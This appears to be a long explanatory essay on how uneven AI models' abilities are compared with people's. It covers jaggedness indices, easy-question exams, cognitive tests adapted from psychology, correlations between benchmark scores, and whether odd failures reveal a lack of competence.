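Both explanations predict that machines will prove theorems before they can tidy a stranger's bedroom, but they differ on running. Running is an old skill in evolutionary terms, but a simulator can detect almost at once whether a robot has fallen over. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company trained one of its robot's controllers entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at the same time. Figure varied the conditions so that the controller would also work on real robots. If evolutionary age mattered most, running should have been among the last skills that machines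 acquired. Easily obtained feedback better explains why they learned to run before they learned to do laundry.

Writing novels and senior management are recent skills that are hard to check. Erdil expected AI to be good at them relatively early, whereas Narayanan's argument implies that progress on both will be slow. Neither offers measurements that would settle this.

Feedback can't be the whole explanation either. Neural networks learned to recognise objects from huge numbers of pictures that people had labelled, and chatbots learned to write from huge amounts of human text. Both relied on having many examples, whereas chess programs could rely on automatic checking. Erdil allows for this, since he also expects AI to do better where it can learn from much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. That part of his theory has held up better than the part about evolution.

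The supply of examples may also explain why Moravec's observation seemed right for so long. People write down what they do consciously and with effort, so there are many written proofs, computer programs and legal arguments. They seldom write down how they fold a towel, because they do it without thinking and nobody needs to be told. Companies that want robots to learn such skills have to collect the data themselves.

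## How uneven are AI systems compared with people?

On the few measures available, AI systems are more uneven than most people. But the best models of late 2026 seldom fail questions that people find easy, and most of their remaining failures involve pictures. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to quantify this unevenness, but nobody appears to have applied it to a broad set of tasks yet.

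### An index of jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) start by comparing a model's score on each task with the scores of a group of people. They express the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

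relative score = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then cap each relative score, for example at 3 in either direction, so that a few enormous results don't swamp the rest. A calculator's relative score for multiplication would otherwise run into the thousands. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the capped scores:

J = √(average of (capped score − mean capped score)²)

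A system that is two standard deviations better than people at every task has an index of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse at every task. With a cap of 3, the highest possible index is also 3, for a system at the upper cap on half the tasks and the lower cap on the other half.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. The AIME is an American mathematics contest with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another.

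| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Relative score | Gemini 3 Pro | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two relative scores. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model did better on both tests, and its performance was more even because it improved much more on the puzzles.

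Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how uneven individual people are. Morris and colleagues use the average of many people as their baseline, though they acknowledge that nobody is equally good at everything. If people's scores on the two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, as scores on two typical mental tests do, the average person would have an index of about 0.4. About one person in 14 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 380 at least as uneven as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

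### Why the example is only an illustration

Morris and colleagues present the figures as a demonstration of the method. The figures are weak evidence of how uneven the models are, because two tasks are too few to show much about a whole profile of abilities. Pairing mathematics with programming would probably have made the same models' abilities look even.

The two human samples also differ in skill. Students have to do well in an earlier contest to enter the AIME, so Morris and colleagues describe that baseline as expert, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more ordinary group. Most adults would struggle to solve even a couple of AIME problems. If adults averaged one problem out of 15, with a standard deviation of one, both models would be more than 12 standard deviations above them and would hit the cap. This change of baseline alone would raise the index to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro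 and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Another problem with the apparent trend is that both tests have a maximum score. A model that got everything right would have relative scores of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, and therefore an index of 0.47. Any model that gets close to full marks on both will look fairly smooth. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already solved an average of 13.2 of the 15 mathematics problems, so its successor had little room to improve on that test.

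A broader version of the index would need a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds. A list of human mental abilities is short and based on research, but may leave out things that machines can do and people can't. A list of practical skills, such as writing and coding, is easier for users to understand, but one European list has about 14,000 entries. A list of the tasks people actually use AI for would change as AI improves.

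None of these lists solves the problem of very easy tasks. If everyone gets full marks on a task, the human standard deviation is zero and the formula doesn't work. If nearly everyone does, a small shortfall produces a very low score. Suppose people average 99% on a counting test, with a standard deviation of one point. A model that scores 95% is four standard deviations below them and gets the lowest possible relative score, the same as a model that can't count at all. For such tasks, a model's failure rate is more informative.

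### How often do the best models fail easy questions?

Kelly and colleagues published an exam in November 2026 to find out how uneven AI systems are compared with people. The best five models got nearly every question right on a single try, but averaged only about 86% when they had to get a question right on every try.

The 86% comes from a demanding test. Its questions form 136 families of four, each consisting of an original question and three close variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each. It can't search the web or run code. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and earning credit for 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 earned credit for 73.7% of families, and the weakest of the 18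 models for 18.6%.

Astra's two scores imply that its mistakes clustered in a few families, where it was wrong roughly 30% of the time. If it had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every answer, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of families. Even where its mistakes clustered, Astra still had some ability, since each of the best five models solved every question in the exam at least once in four tries.

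According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, and the exam includes an original question only if at least three of four raters got it right. The best models therefore did better on one try than the raters, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen the questions because models had failed them and people mostly had not. The comparison is rough because only four raters answered each question. It is also unclear how people would do on the stricter test. A person who erred at random on 9% of answers would get every question right in only about 21% of families, but people's mistakes probably cluster too.

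So the exam shows that the best models still get some questions wrong that most people get right, and that a model that answers one version of a question correctly may get the next version wrong. It does not show that the best models are worse than people at easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out why such errors matter for AI systems that carry out long tasks alone. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time has only an even chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

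To create the exam, Kelly and colleagues started with failures that people had shared widely on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. A question qualified if the five models used in the selection answered it wrong even once in 20 tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how common such failures are among all the easy things people ask AI to do, where the rate is presumably lower.

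### Giving people and models the same tests

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) compared people and models more directly. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to study people's reasoning, memory and flexibility, and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each test had text and picture versions.

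In one test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token. Each time the player finds one, another appears in a box that has not yet held a token, until every box has held one. A good player avoids reopening boxes that are known to be empty or have already held a token. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of moves that were not avoidable errors.

The 11 human participants scored 0.90 on average when they had to remember where they had looked, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, because a language model has no memory of earlier turns unless their text is supplied again. Several models still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added a text description containing only information already in the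 pictures.

The same split appeared in a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of patterns. In an earlier study, people got about 81% of the picture version right, but nine participants averaged 43% to 44% on a version made of letters and symbols. Models did better with symbols than with pictures. GPT-5 got 54% of the symbol puzzles right when it chose from eight options and about 60% when it wrote the answer itself.

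Models came closest to people in the third test, which involves sorting cards by a rule, such as colour or shape, that changes without warning. The weaker models made most of their mistakes after they had found the right rule, when they stopped using it or went back to one that had already proved wrong.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to use information they already have. The claim about people is well supported, though by a very small sample, but the claim about models is less certain. GPT-5 did better when it received text, which suggests that it could use the information once it had read it and that its difficulty was in reading the picture. Haznitrama and colleagues reply, in effect, that the stronger models seldom chose boxes that didn't exist and more often reopened boxes they should have left alone. But a model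 that misread the grid could also reopen the wrong box. No model had to play from memory, so the test could not have shown whether models would struggle to remember.

The models also differed in how closely their difficulties matched people's. Eight of the ten did no better, or did worse, on the versions that people found easier. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose patterns of scores correlated with the human pattern at 0.72 and 0.79, respectively, compared with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two people. On these tests, then, human difficulty predicted the two best models' difficulties about as well as it predicts another person's. All ten models are now at least a year or so old, and three tests are too few to show whether this holds elsewhere.

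### Why are some abilities so far behind?

#### Pictures are harder than text

Developers built language models to process text and added pictures later, and several results suggest that this still holds the models back. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In Rojas's breakdown of these mistakes, 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. These shares are high partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture, but models still got questions with pictures wrong at least about twice as often as questions without them.

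Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. This makes sense if the models misread the picture at the start, because further reasoning starts from that mistake.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 wrong answers that AI models gave to questions people can answer intuitively from a picture, such as whether an object would fit somewhere. It attributes 53% of them to misperceiving what was visible, 41% to wrong guesses about what the picture implied but did not show, and only 5% to faulty abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them did so for the same reason, which suggests that the cause lies in how developers generally build and train these models rather than in one company's oversight.

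The GPT-5 experiment is the best evidence for this explanation because it changed only the form of the input. But the explanation does not cover failures in text, which made up about a quarter of the wrong answers in the Google exam.

#### Some work is easier to reward

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, offers several other explanations in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. The first is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. This works very well when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. Toner contrasts this with business strategy, which may take years to prove right or wrong, and with planning a child's summer, where a parent has to consider dates, reviews and which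 camps the child's friends will attend. The planning isn't intellectually difficult, but it is hard to score.

This is close to Narayanan's argument about feedback, and it explains the strength in mathematics well, but not the failure to count mugs. A company could easily check a model's count of objects in millions of computer-generated pictures, so counting should be among the skills that such training improves most. Either companies have not put much effort into training models to count, or rewards can't fully make up for poor vision.

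Morris and colleagues suggest two ideas for developers to test. The first is that training a model on particular goals may make its abilities more uneven. The second is that using more data, or more varied data, at the earlier stage when the model learns from existing text and pictures may make its abilities more even. This fits the earlier observation that there are far more written proofs than written accounts of how to fold a towel.

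#### Some work depends on things nobody has written down

A model can use only the information it receives. Toner points out that a programmer can often give it a whole project as text, but a colleague of hers who manages research grants could not. That colleague has to use several awkward university websites, know which instructions are out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them.

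A model could fail at this job without lacking any ability, since a brilliant new employee would also fail at it in the first week. But the employee would gradually learn by asking people and remembering the answers. A company could connect a model to the same websites and keep notes for it, but Toner expects that much of this work would have to be redone at the next university.

Toner also mentions settings where someone is trying to trick the system, and work that is partly physical. A scientist using AI for her own research has no reason to deceive it, but an AI that deals with the public may receive messages with hidden instructions meant to make it misbehave. Physical experience can matter even in jobs that look purely mental. Toner's husband, a chemist, often has to build a part, find out why it doesn't work and build another. She doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering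 could advise him as well as an experienced colleague on a video call could.

These last explanations are more about where AI is useful than about what it can do in a test, so they may explain unevenness that users notice but benchmarks don't measure. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction and propose measuring both, because a user who doesn't know how to phrase a request may also get much worse results than you'd expect from the model's scores.

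#### Evolution and training

The broadest explanation for why AI and human abilities differ is that evolution shaped people's abilities and training shaped the models'. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) calls this the standard answer. Like the evolutionary account of Moravec's paradox, it does not reliably predict where the differences will be, because AI has already matched or overtaken people at skills such as recognising faces and using language.

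### Is the unevenness shrinking?

People disagree about how uneven AI systems are partly because they mean different things by "uneven". A system's *floor* is the level it reaches on all tasks in a set, and a *spike* is a task on which it far exceeds that level. Floors and performance on spikes have both been rising. Coey argues that the gap between them is growing, because the best results keep improving while every model still makes basic mistakes on some tasks. Morris and colleagues give an example in which the gap seems to be shrinking.

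The cap in their index can produce this disagreement by itself. Suppose an AI is five standard deviations above people in mathematics and one below them in vision, and a year later it is 20 above them in mathematics and one above them in vision. Its index rises from 3 to 9.5 without a cap, but falls from 2 to 1 with a cap of 3, because the capped index counts both mathematics scores as 3. Someone who wants to know whether AI will keep failing at things people find easy should look at its weakest abilities and can ignore how far its strongest ones exceed people's, but someone who wants to know whether AI is becoming more like a person should consider both.

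There is fairly good evidence that the worst performance of AI systems is improving. Many of the failures people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have disappeared, as Metz reported. In the Google exam, the better models were also more consistent. The gap between the share of families a model could solve at least once and the share it solved every time was 7.6 percentage points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst.

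AI has also caught up with people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement, including how objects would be arranged after something in a scene moved. On pictures of real scenes, GPT-6 Astra did better than people in every category. It got 94.2% on questions about relations, such as which object is closer, while people got 87.2%. On questions that involved a distance in centimetres, Astra got 85.6% and people 71.3%. People also tended to answer as if nothing had moved. On one kind of question about which object was nearer or farther, they were right only 54% of the time when the movement changed the answer, and every wrong answer they gave had been correct before the movement.

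In that test, a model was more reliable than people at something that sounds like ordinary common sense, and both did worse on the same kind of question. The comparison is only a rough guide because people and models answered different selections of questions. People still did better than all the standard models on simulated scenes.

Progress has been uneven even within vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them and tied for first in three, but Qwen-3.8-Max did better on colour perception and on connecting abstract concepts with pictures. Before the test's makers added Astra, all eight models tested had failed the same 16% of questions in all three attempts. A user who switches to a model with a higher overall score may therefore find it worse at some tasks.

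There is no good evidence in either direction about the gap between floor and spikes. Coey gives no measurements, and the index from Morris and colleagues covers two tests and two models from the same company. A better test would calculate the index, with and without the cap, for several generations of models, using the same broad set of tasks and the same human sample for all of them. The tasks would have to be hard enough to leave the later models room to improve.

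Toner expects the unevenness to last, though she thinks AI may eventually do most or all things better than people. She compares it to mixing hot and cold liquid, where the temperature evens out eventually but hot and cold patches can persist for a long time. She argues against people who expect AI to become a "drop-in" replacement for any office worker, or who think AI will quickly fix its own weaknesses once it can do AI research. Morris and colleagues also expect unevenness to last, but concede that a sufficiently advanced system might be able to teach itself whatever it was bad at.

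How quickly AI systems could overcome a weakness would depend on its cause. If models miscount because of how they process pictures, better research could correct this in every copy of a model at once. But to give models a grant manager's knowledge of whom to phone, someone would have to collect it separately at each university.

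## Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

AI abilities rise and fall together on most of the tests that researchers use. Models that do well in mathematics usually do well in programming, science and reading too, and their scores correlate more strongly than people's do. This is the best evidence for judging AI by the human pattern of abilities, because it suggests that a model's success in one field helps predict its success in others. But the correlations come from comparing AI models with each other, so they can miss weaknesses that the models share.

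### How strongly do the scores correlate?

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed language models' test scores the way psychologists analyse people's scores on a set of mental tests. The published version uses scores downloaded in March 2024 from a public website for sharing models. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and specialised knowledge.

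All 66 correlations between the tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac give as typical for people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences between models.

Some of this strength comes from the tests. They had a median of 300 questions and models don't get tired, so chance affected the scores less than it affects people's. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests also didn't measure spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests usually produces higher correlations. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

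If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means a model in the top half on one test has about a 76% chance of being in the top half on another, compared with about 67% for a person taking two typical mental tests.

Later analyses with other models and tests gave similar results. Haznitrama and colleagues ran one alongside their experiments with psychological tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used scores from July 2026 and counted a model more than once if it had several settings for how long it reasons. Krakauer used far fewer models.

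| | Models | Tests | Share of differences that one dimension accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the methods differ, but all are 60% or higher, compared with the usual 40–60% for people.

The research organisation Epoch AI examined 17 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

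The pattern extends beyond exam questions. Four of the tests in Zhu's analysis imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. A model's average score on the other tests predicted 77% of the differences between models on these four. A new model's leap in mathematics is therefore probably relevant to office work too.

### Newer models are better at everything

Correlations like these can arise even if the abilities have little to do with each other. Among children aged 6 to 16, for example, reading ability correlates with throwing distance because older children are better at both.

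Suppose three generations of AI models average 30, 50 and 70 points on both a mathematics test and a law test. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's mathematics and law scores are unrelated. Across all three generations, the two tests will still correlate at 0.73, but that correlation won't help anyone choose between two models of the same generation.

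Within a generation, real models' abilities do rise and fall together, but less strongly than they do across all generations. When Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict, the share of variation in scores that one dimension accounted for fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the general factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from about 75% to 60%. Zhu's sample was small enough that the true change could be zero or more than 30 percentage points.

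Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that adjusting for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, lowered the average correlation between 19 kinds of task from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the usual level for people.

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. When the analysis included size, the single dominant factor split into two large ones. But this analysis also stretched out scores near 0% and 100%, and doing that without including size produced almost the same split. The split therefore seems to come mostly from stretching the scores.

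Researchers may not need to remove the effect of size. If larger models are better at everything because they are larger, size is a real reason their abilities go together. Removing it makes sense for someone choosing between two models of the same size, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model that is good at mathematics will be good at law.

#### Related models and familiar tests

Many of the models in these studies are also closely related. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and pointed out that many were modified, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Treating these versions as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and gives the largest model families too much influence.

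Shared training data can also raise the correlations, because a model trained on more of the same text will do better on every subject that text covers. Krakauer adds that developers work to improve their models' scores on well-known benchmarks. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that existing models also help determine which benchmarks people create.

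### One ability or many?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the correlations. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

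On tasks that no developer has worked on, a better model should still do better in the deep world, but there is no reason to expect this in the contingent world.

Epoch AI found that general capability, the main dimension in its data, accounted for about half of the differences between models. A second dimension was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers to carry out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called this dimension "Claudiness".

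Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on tasks a model carries out by itself. If all progress came from one ability, this work should have made Claude equally outstanding at mathematics. Epoch AI regards Claude's weaker mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is slight because a company's priorities could produce small differences even if most progress came from a shared ability.

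Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, noticed similar specialisation. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their general level predicted and worse on one involving pictures. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is whether general capability predicts performance on an unusual task that was not in the models' training. The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come close to this. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, as one would expect in the deep world. But scores on the tests' abstract picture puzzles correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true figure could easily be above 0.5 or below zero. The low correlation is therefore too uncertain to rely on, but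 it is a reason to test more models.

#### How many dimensions are there?

The number of dimensions researchers find depends partly on their method. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of 29 models and 27 tasks, found three. Zhu cites a later study that found eight, but his own statistical rule supported only one. Even so, three dimensions predicted 81% of the differences on the work-like tests, compared with 77% for a simple average. That advantage disappeared when he used a different kind of prediction method, which was less accurate overall.

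After Krakauer subtracted the general factor from the scores on five tests, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as evidence that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities, but the subtraction alone would have produced nearly the same average. Because all five tests reflected the general factor about equally, what is left of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Advanced mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

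### Did reasoning models weaken the pattern?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four tests:

| Period | Models | Share that one dimension accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
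| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

The last figure rests on four models, which is far too few, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four models, even four unrelated tests would give about 60% on average. The four models were also among the best of their time, and differences between models shrink as scores approach full marks, which makes any correlation harder to see. When Krakauer added the newer models to all the earlier ones, one dimension still accounted for 93% of the differences.

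Training that rewards correct answers improves some skills more than others, so it could plausibly loosen the links between them. Zhu's data from July 2026 show no collapse in these links, but they mix models of different ages and so can't rule out that the links are weaker among the newest ones. Checking this properly would require several dozen recent models and tests that none of them has nearly mastered.

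### Why a general factor does not make a profile human

Even a perfect positive manifold, in which a model that is better than other models at one task is also better at the rest, would support only half of the human template. The tasks that are easy or hard for models could still differ from those that are easy or hard for people.

Suppose three models and one person take a mathematics test and a set of visual puzzles:

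| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 5 |
| Model B | 50 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 35 |
| Person | 40 | 95 |

Among the models, the two tests correlate at about 0.997, so a single general factor describes their scores almost perfectly. But every model scores lower on the puzzles than on the mathematics, while the person scores much higher. The person got 40 in mathematics, which on the models' pattern would predict about 14 on the puzzles, but got 95. Including the person reduces the correlation to 0.09.

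A correlation depends on how far each score is from the average for that test, not on how high that average is. If all three models gained 50 points on the puzzles, their profiles would look much more like a person's, but the correlation would not change.

Real models show something similar. Haznitrama and colleagues found a strong general factor across 156 models. They also found, in their own experiments, that eight out of ten models had difficulties that did not match people's.

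The correlations also can't reveal a weakness that all models share, just as correlations between people's scores can't reveal the basic skills that almost everyone has. This means that correlations leave out mostly competence in people but may leave out incompetence in AI.

A general factor is a good reason to expect that a model with record scores in mathematics will also beat older models at programming. It is a much weaker reason to expect that a model better than most mathematicians at mathematics will be better than most lawyers at law, because that also depends on how hard each field is for AI compared with people.

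### Putting people on the same scale as AI

Epoch AI uses the correlations to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues developed the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It resembles the formula for scoring human exams, with an added slope for each benchmark:

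expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together from the scores. A benchmark counts as difficult here if AI models do badly on it, even if people find it easy. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, but they used one for simplicity. This number works fairly well for comparing models. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounted for an average of 71% of the differences in scores.

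In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add groups of people to this scale, from average adults to experts in a field. Leading models scored higher than some of the experts, who worked under time limits. The lab cautions that reaching expert level here means only matching the experts' accuracy on these closed-ended questions.

Tests that people find trivial cause a deeper problem. The formula gives a test-taker with higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark. Suppose a person beats a model on visual puzzles, but the model beats the person on graduate-level science questions. The person would need a higher capability than the model to fit the first result and a lower one to fit the second, so no single number for each of them can fit both, whatever difficulties and slopes the benchmarks have.

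When the scale covers only AI models, this conflict seldom arises, because the models that do better at science usually do better at the puzzles too. The lab kept people on a single scale by leaving out the tests they find very easy, but those are the tests on which people have the biggest advantage over AI. Someone who saw only the lab's chart could conclude that the best models had generally overtaken experts.

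Rating each test-taker on several scales removes the contradiction. In a version with four scales, the leading models of summer 2026 rank above every human group in scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they rank below human experts and probably above the average person. The data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently from the other six.

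## What does an easy failure or a hard success reveal about an AI?

A surprising result is good evidence about the skill the task required and weaker evidence about the AI's other skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, arguing that a bizarre mistake doesn't by itself count against an AI's general intelligence. They also argue that a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI has the range of abilities a person with that score would have.

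Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them, so they argue against placing all minds on one scale from less to more intelligent. On such a scale, a single mistake that no person would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would be enough to place a system far below us. On their definition, an AI may be excellent at many things and hopeless at a few. People have blind spots too. Optical illusions would make us look ridiculous to a creature that didn't see them, but nobody thinks they show that people lack general intelligence.

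An AI system has many separate abilities, which is a good reason not to write it off because of one mistake. But those abilities can still be related. AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and a mistake can likewise be evidence about similar tasks. How strong that evidence is depends on why the system made the mistake.

### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Sometimes a test hides what the one being tested knows. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction from linguistics and the study of infants. *Competence* is what a person or animal knows, and *performance* is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they expect things to fall. They drop toys because they have poor control of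 their hands.

A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees don't have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which suggests his vocal tract was not the main obstacle.

To compare people and machines fairly, Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each. For example, image-recognition programs have labeled meaningless swirls and bars "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, people's choices matched the program's more often than chance would predict, so the strange labels were partly a result of the forced choice.

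Other failures remained after these checks. Nine image-recognition networks could learn to tell whether one shape was inside or touching another, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People had no trouble with this task, though they and the networks chose between the same two answers, and poor resolution didn't explain the networks' failure. Firestone concludes that those networks really did lack something. They are far older than today's models, so the example supports his method but no claim about current AI.

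### How many r's are there in "strawberry"?

In 2024, many people shared screenshots of chatbots that answered "two" to this question. A child who can spell the word would say three.

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into chunks called tokens and replaces each one with a number. "Strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers rather than ten letters. To count the r's, it must have learned how each chunk is spelled.

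A tester could put people in the same position by giving them the three numbers and asking how many r's are in the text they stand for. Someone who had memorised the codebook could answer, but a wrong answer would be weak evidence that the person couldn't count to three.

A simple check is to put spaces between the word's letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, its problem was with spelling. If it still miscounts, the tokens can't be the whole explanation. A model might also spell the word correctly when asked but miscount when it answers straight away. In that case it has the information but doesn't use it without a prompt. Whether that counts as lacking the ability depends partly on the definition, but the user at least knows to ask for the spelling first.

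The original question is no longer very useful as a test because it is so famous that the answer is almost certainly in newer models' training data. A tester would need to use less familiar words.

### When a small change breaks a skill

Sceptics can accept all of this and still have a strong argument, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. She uses a problem from a study by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems with an irrelevant detail like this.

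A pupil who understands the original problem should see that size doesn't matter. If the extra detail leads a model to a wrong answer, its earlier right answers probably came from something narrower than understanding, such as a resemblance to problems in its training data. Mitchell describes other high scores that didn't reflect the ability being tested. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A network that was good at spotting malignant skin lesions relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Mitchell mentions a system that scored well on a test of inference by learning which keywords tended to go with the right answers.

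Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that the AI critic Gary Marcus made a similar charge in 2018. He called deep learning, the method behind these systems, "superficial" and accused its admirers of "overattribution", or crediting a system with concepts it had not learned. One of his examples was images that researchers had altered to fool image-recognition programs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that, according to a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, the programs respond consistently to real patterns in such images that people can't see. That is a good answer about images, but it doesn't apply to the kiwi problem, where people can see everything the AI is given.

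Pointing out that intelligence has many dimensions does not answer Mitchell's argument. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to concluding from a failure at one task that a system is bad at others. Mitchell makes a more modest inference, which is often sound, that the system was never as good at the first task as its score implied.

The best reply is that human skills are also less general than they seem. In a well-known logic puzzle, people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most succeed when it is about who may drink alcohol, even though the logic is the same. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls forgetting this "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* explains as scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. To find out whether the kiwi problem separates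 models from people, someone would have to give the altered problems to schoolchildren as well.

It would also be better to ask how general a skill is than whether it is general. A model whose score falls from 95% to 90% on altered problems has learned something different from one whose score falls to 30%. In Google's exam of easy questions, the best model was far more consistent than the weakest across variants of a question. Mitchell's objection therefore applies much more strongly to some models than to others.

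### Can a model define a concept without having it?

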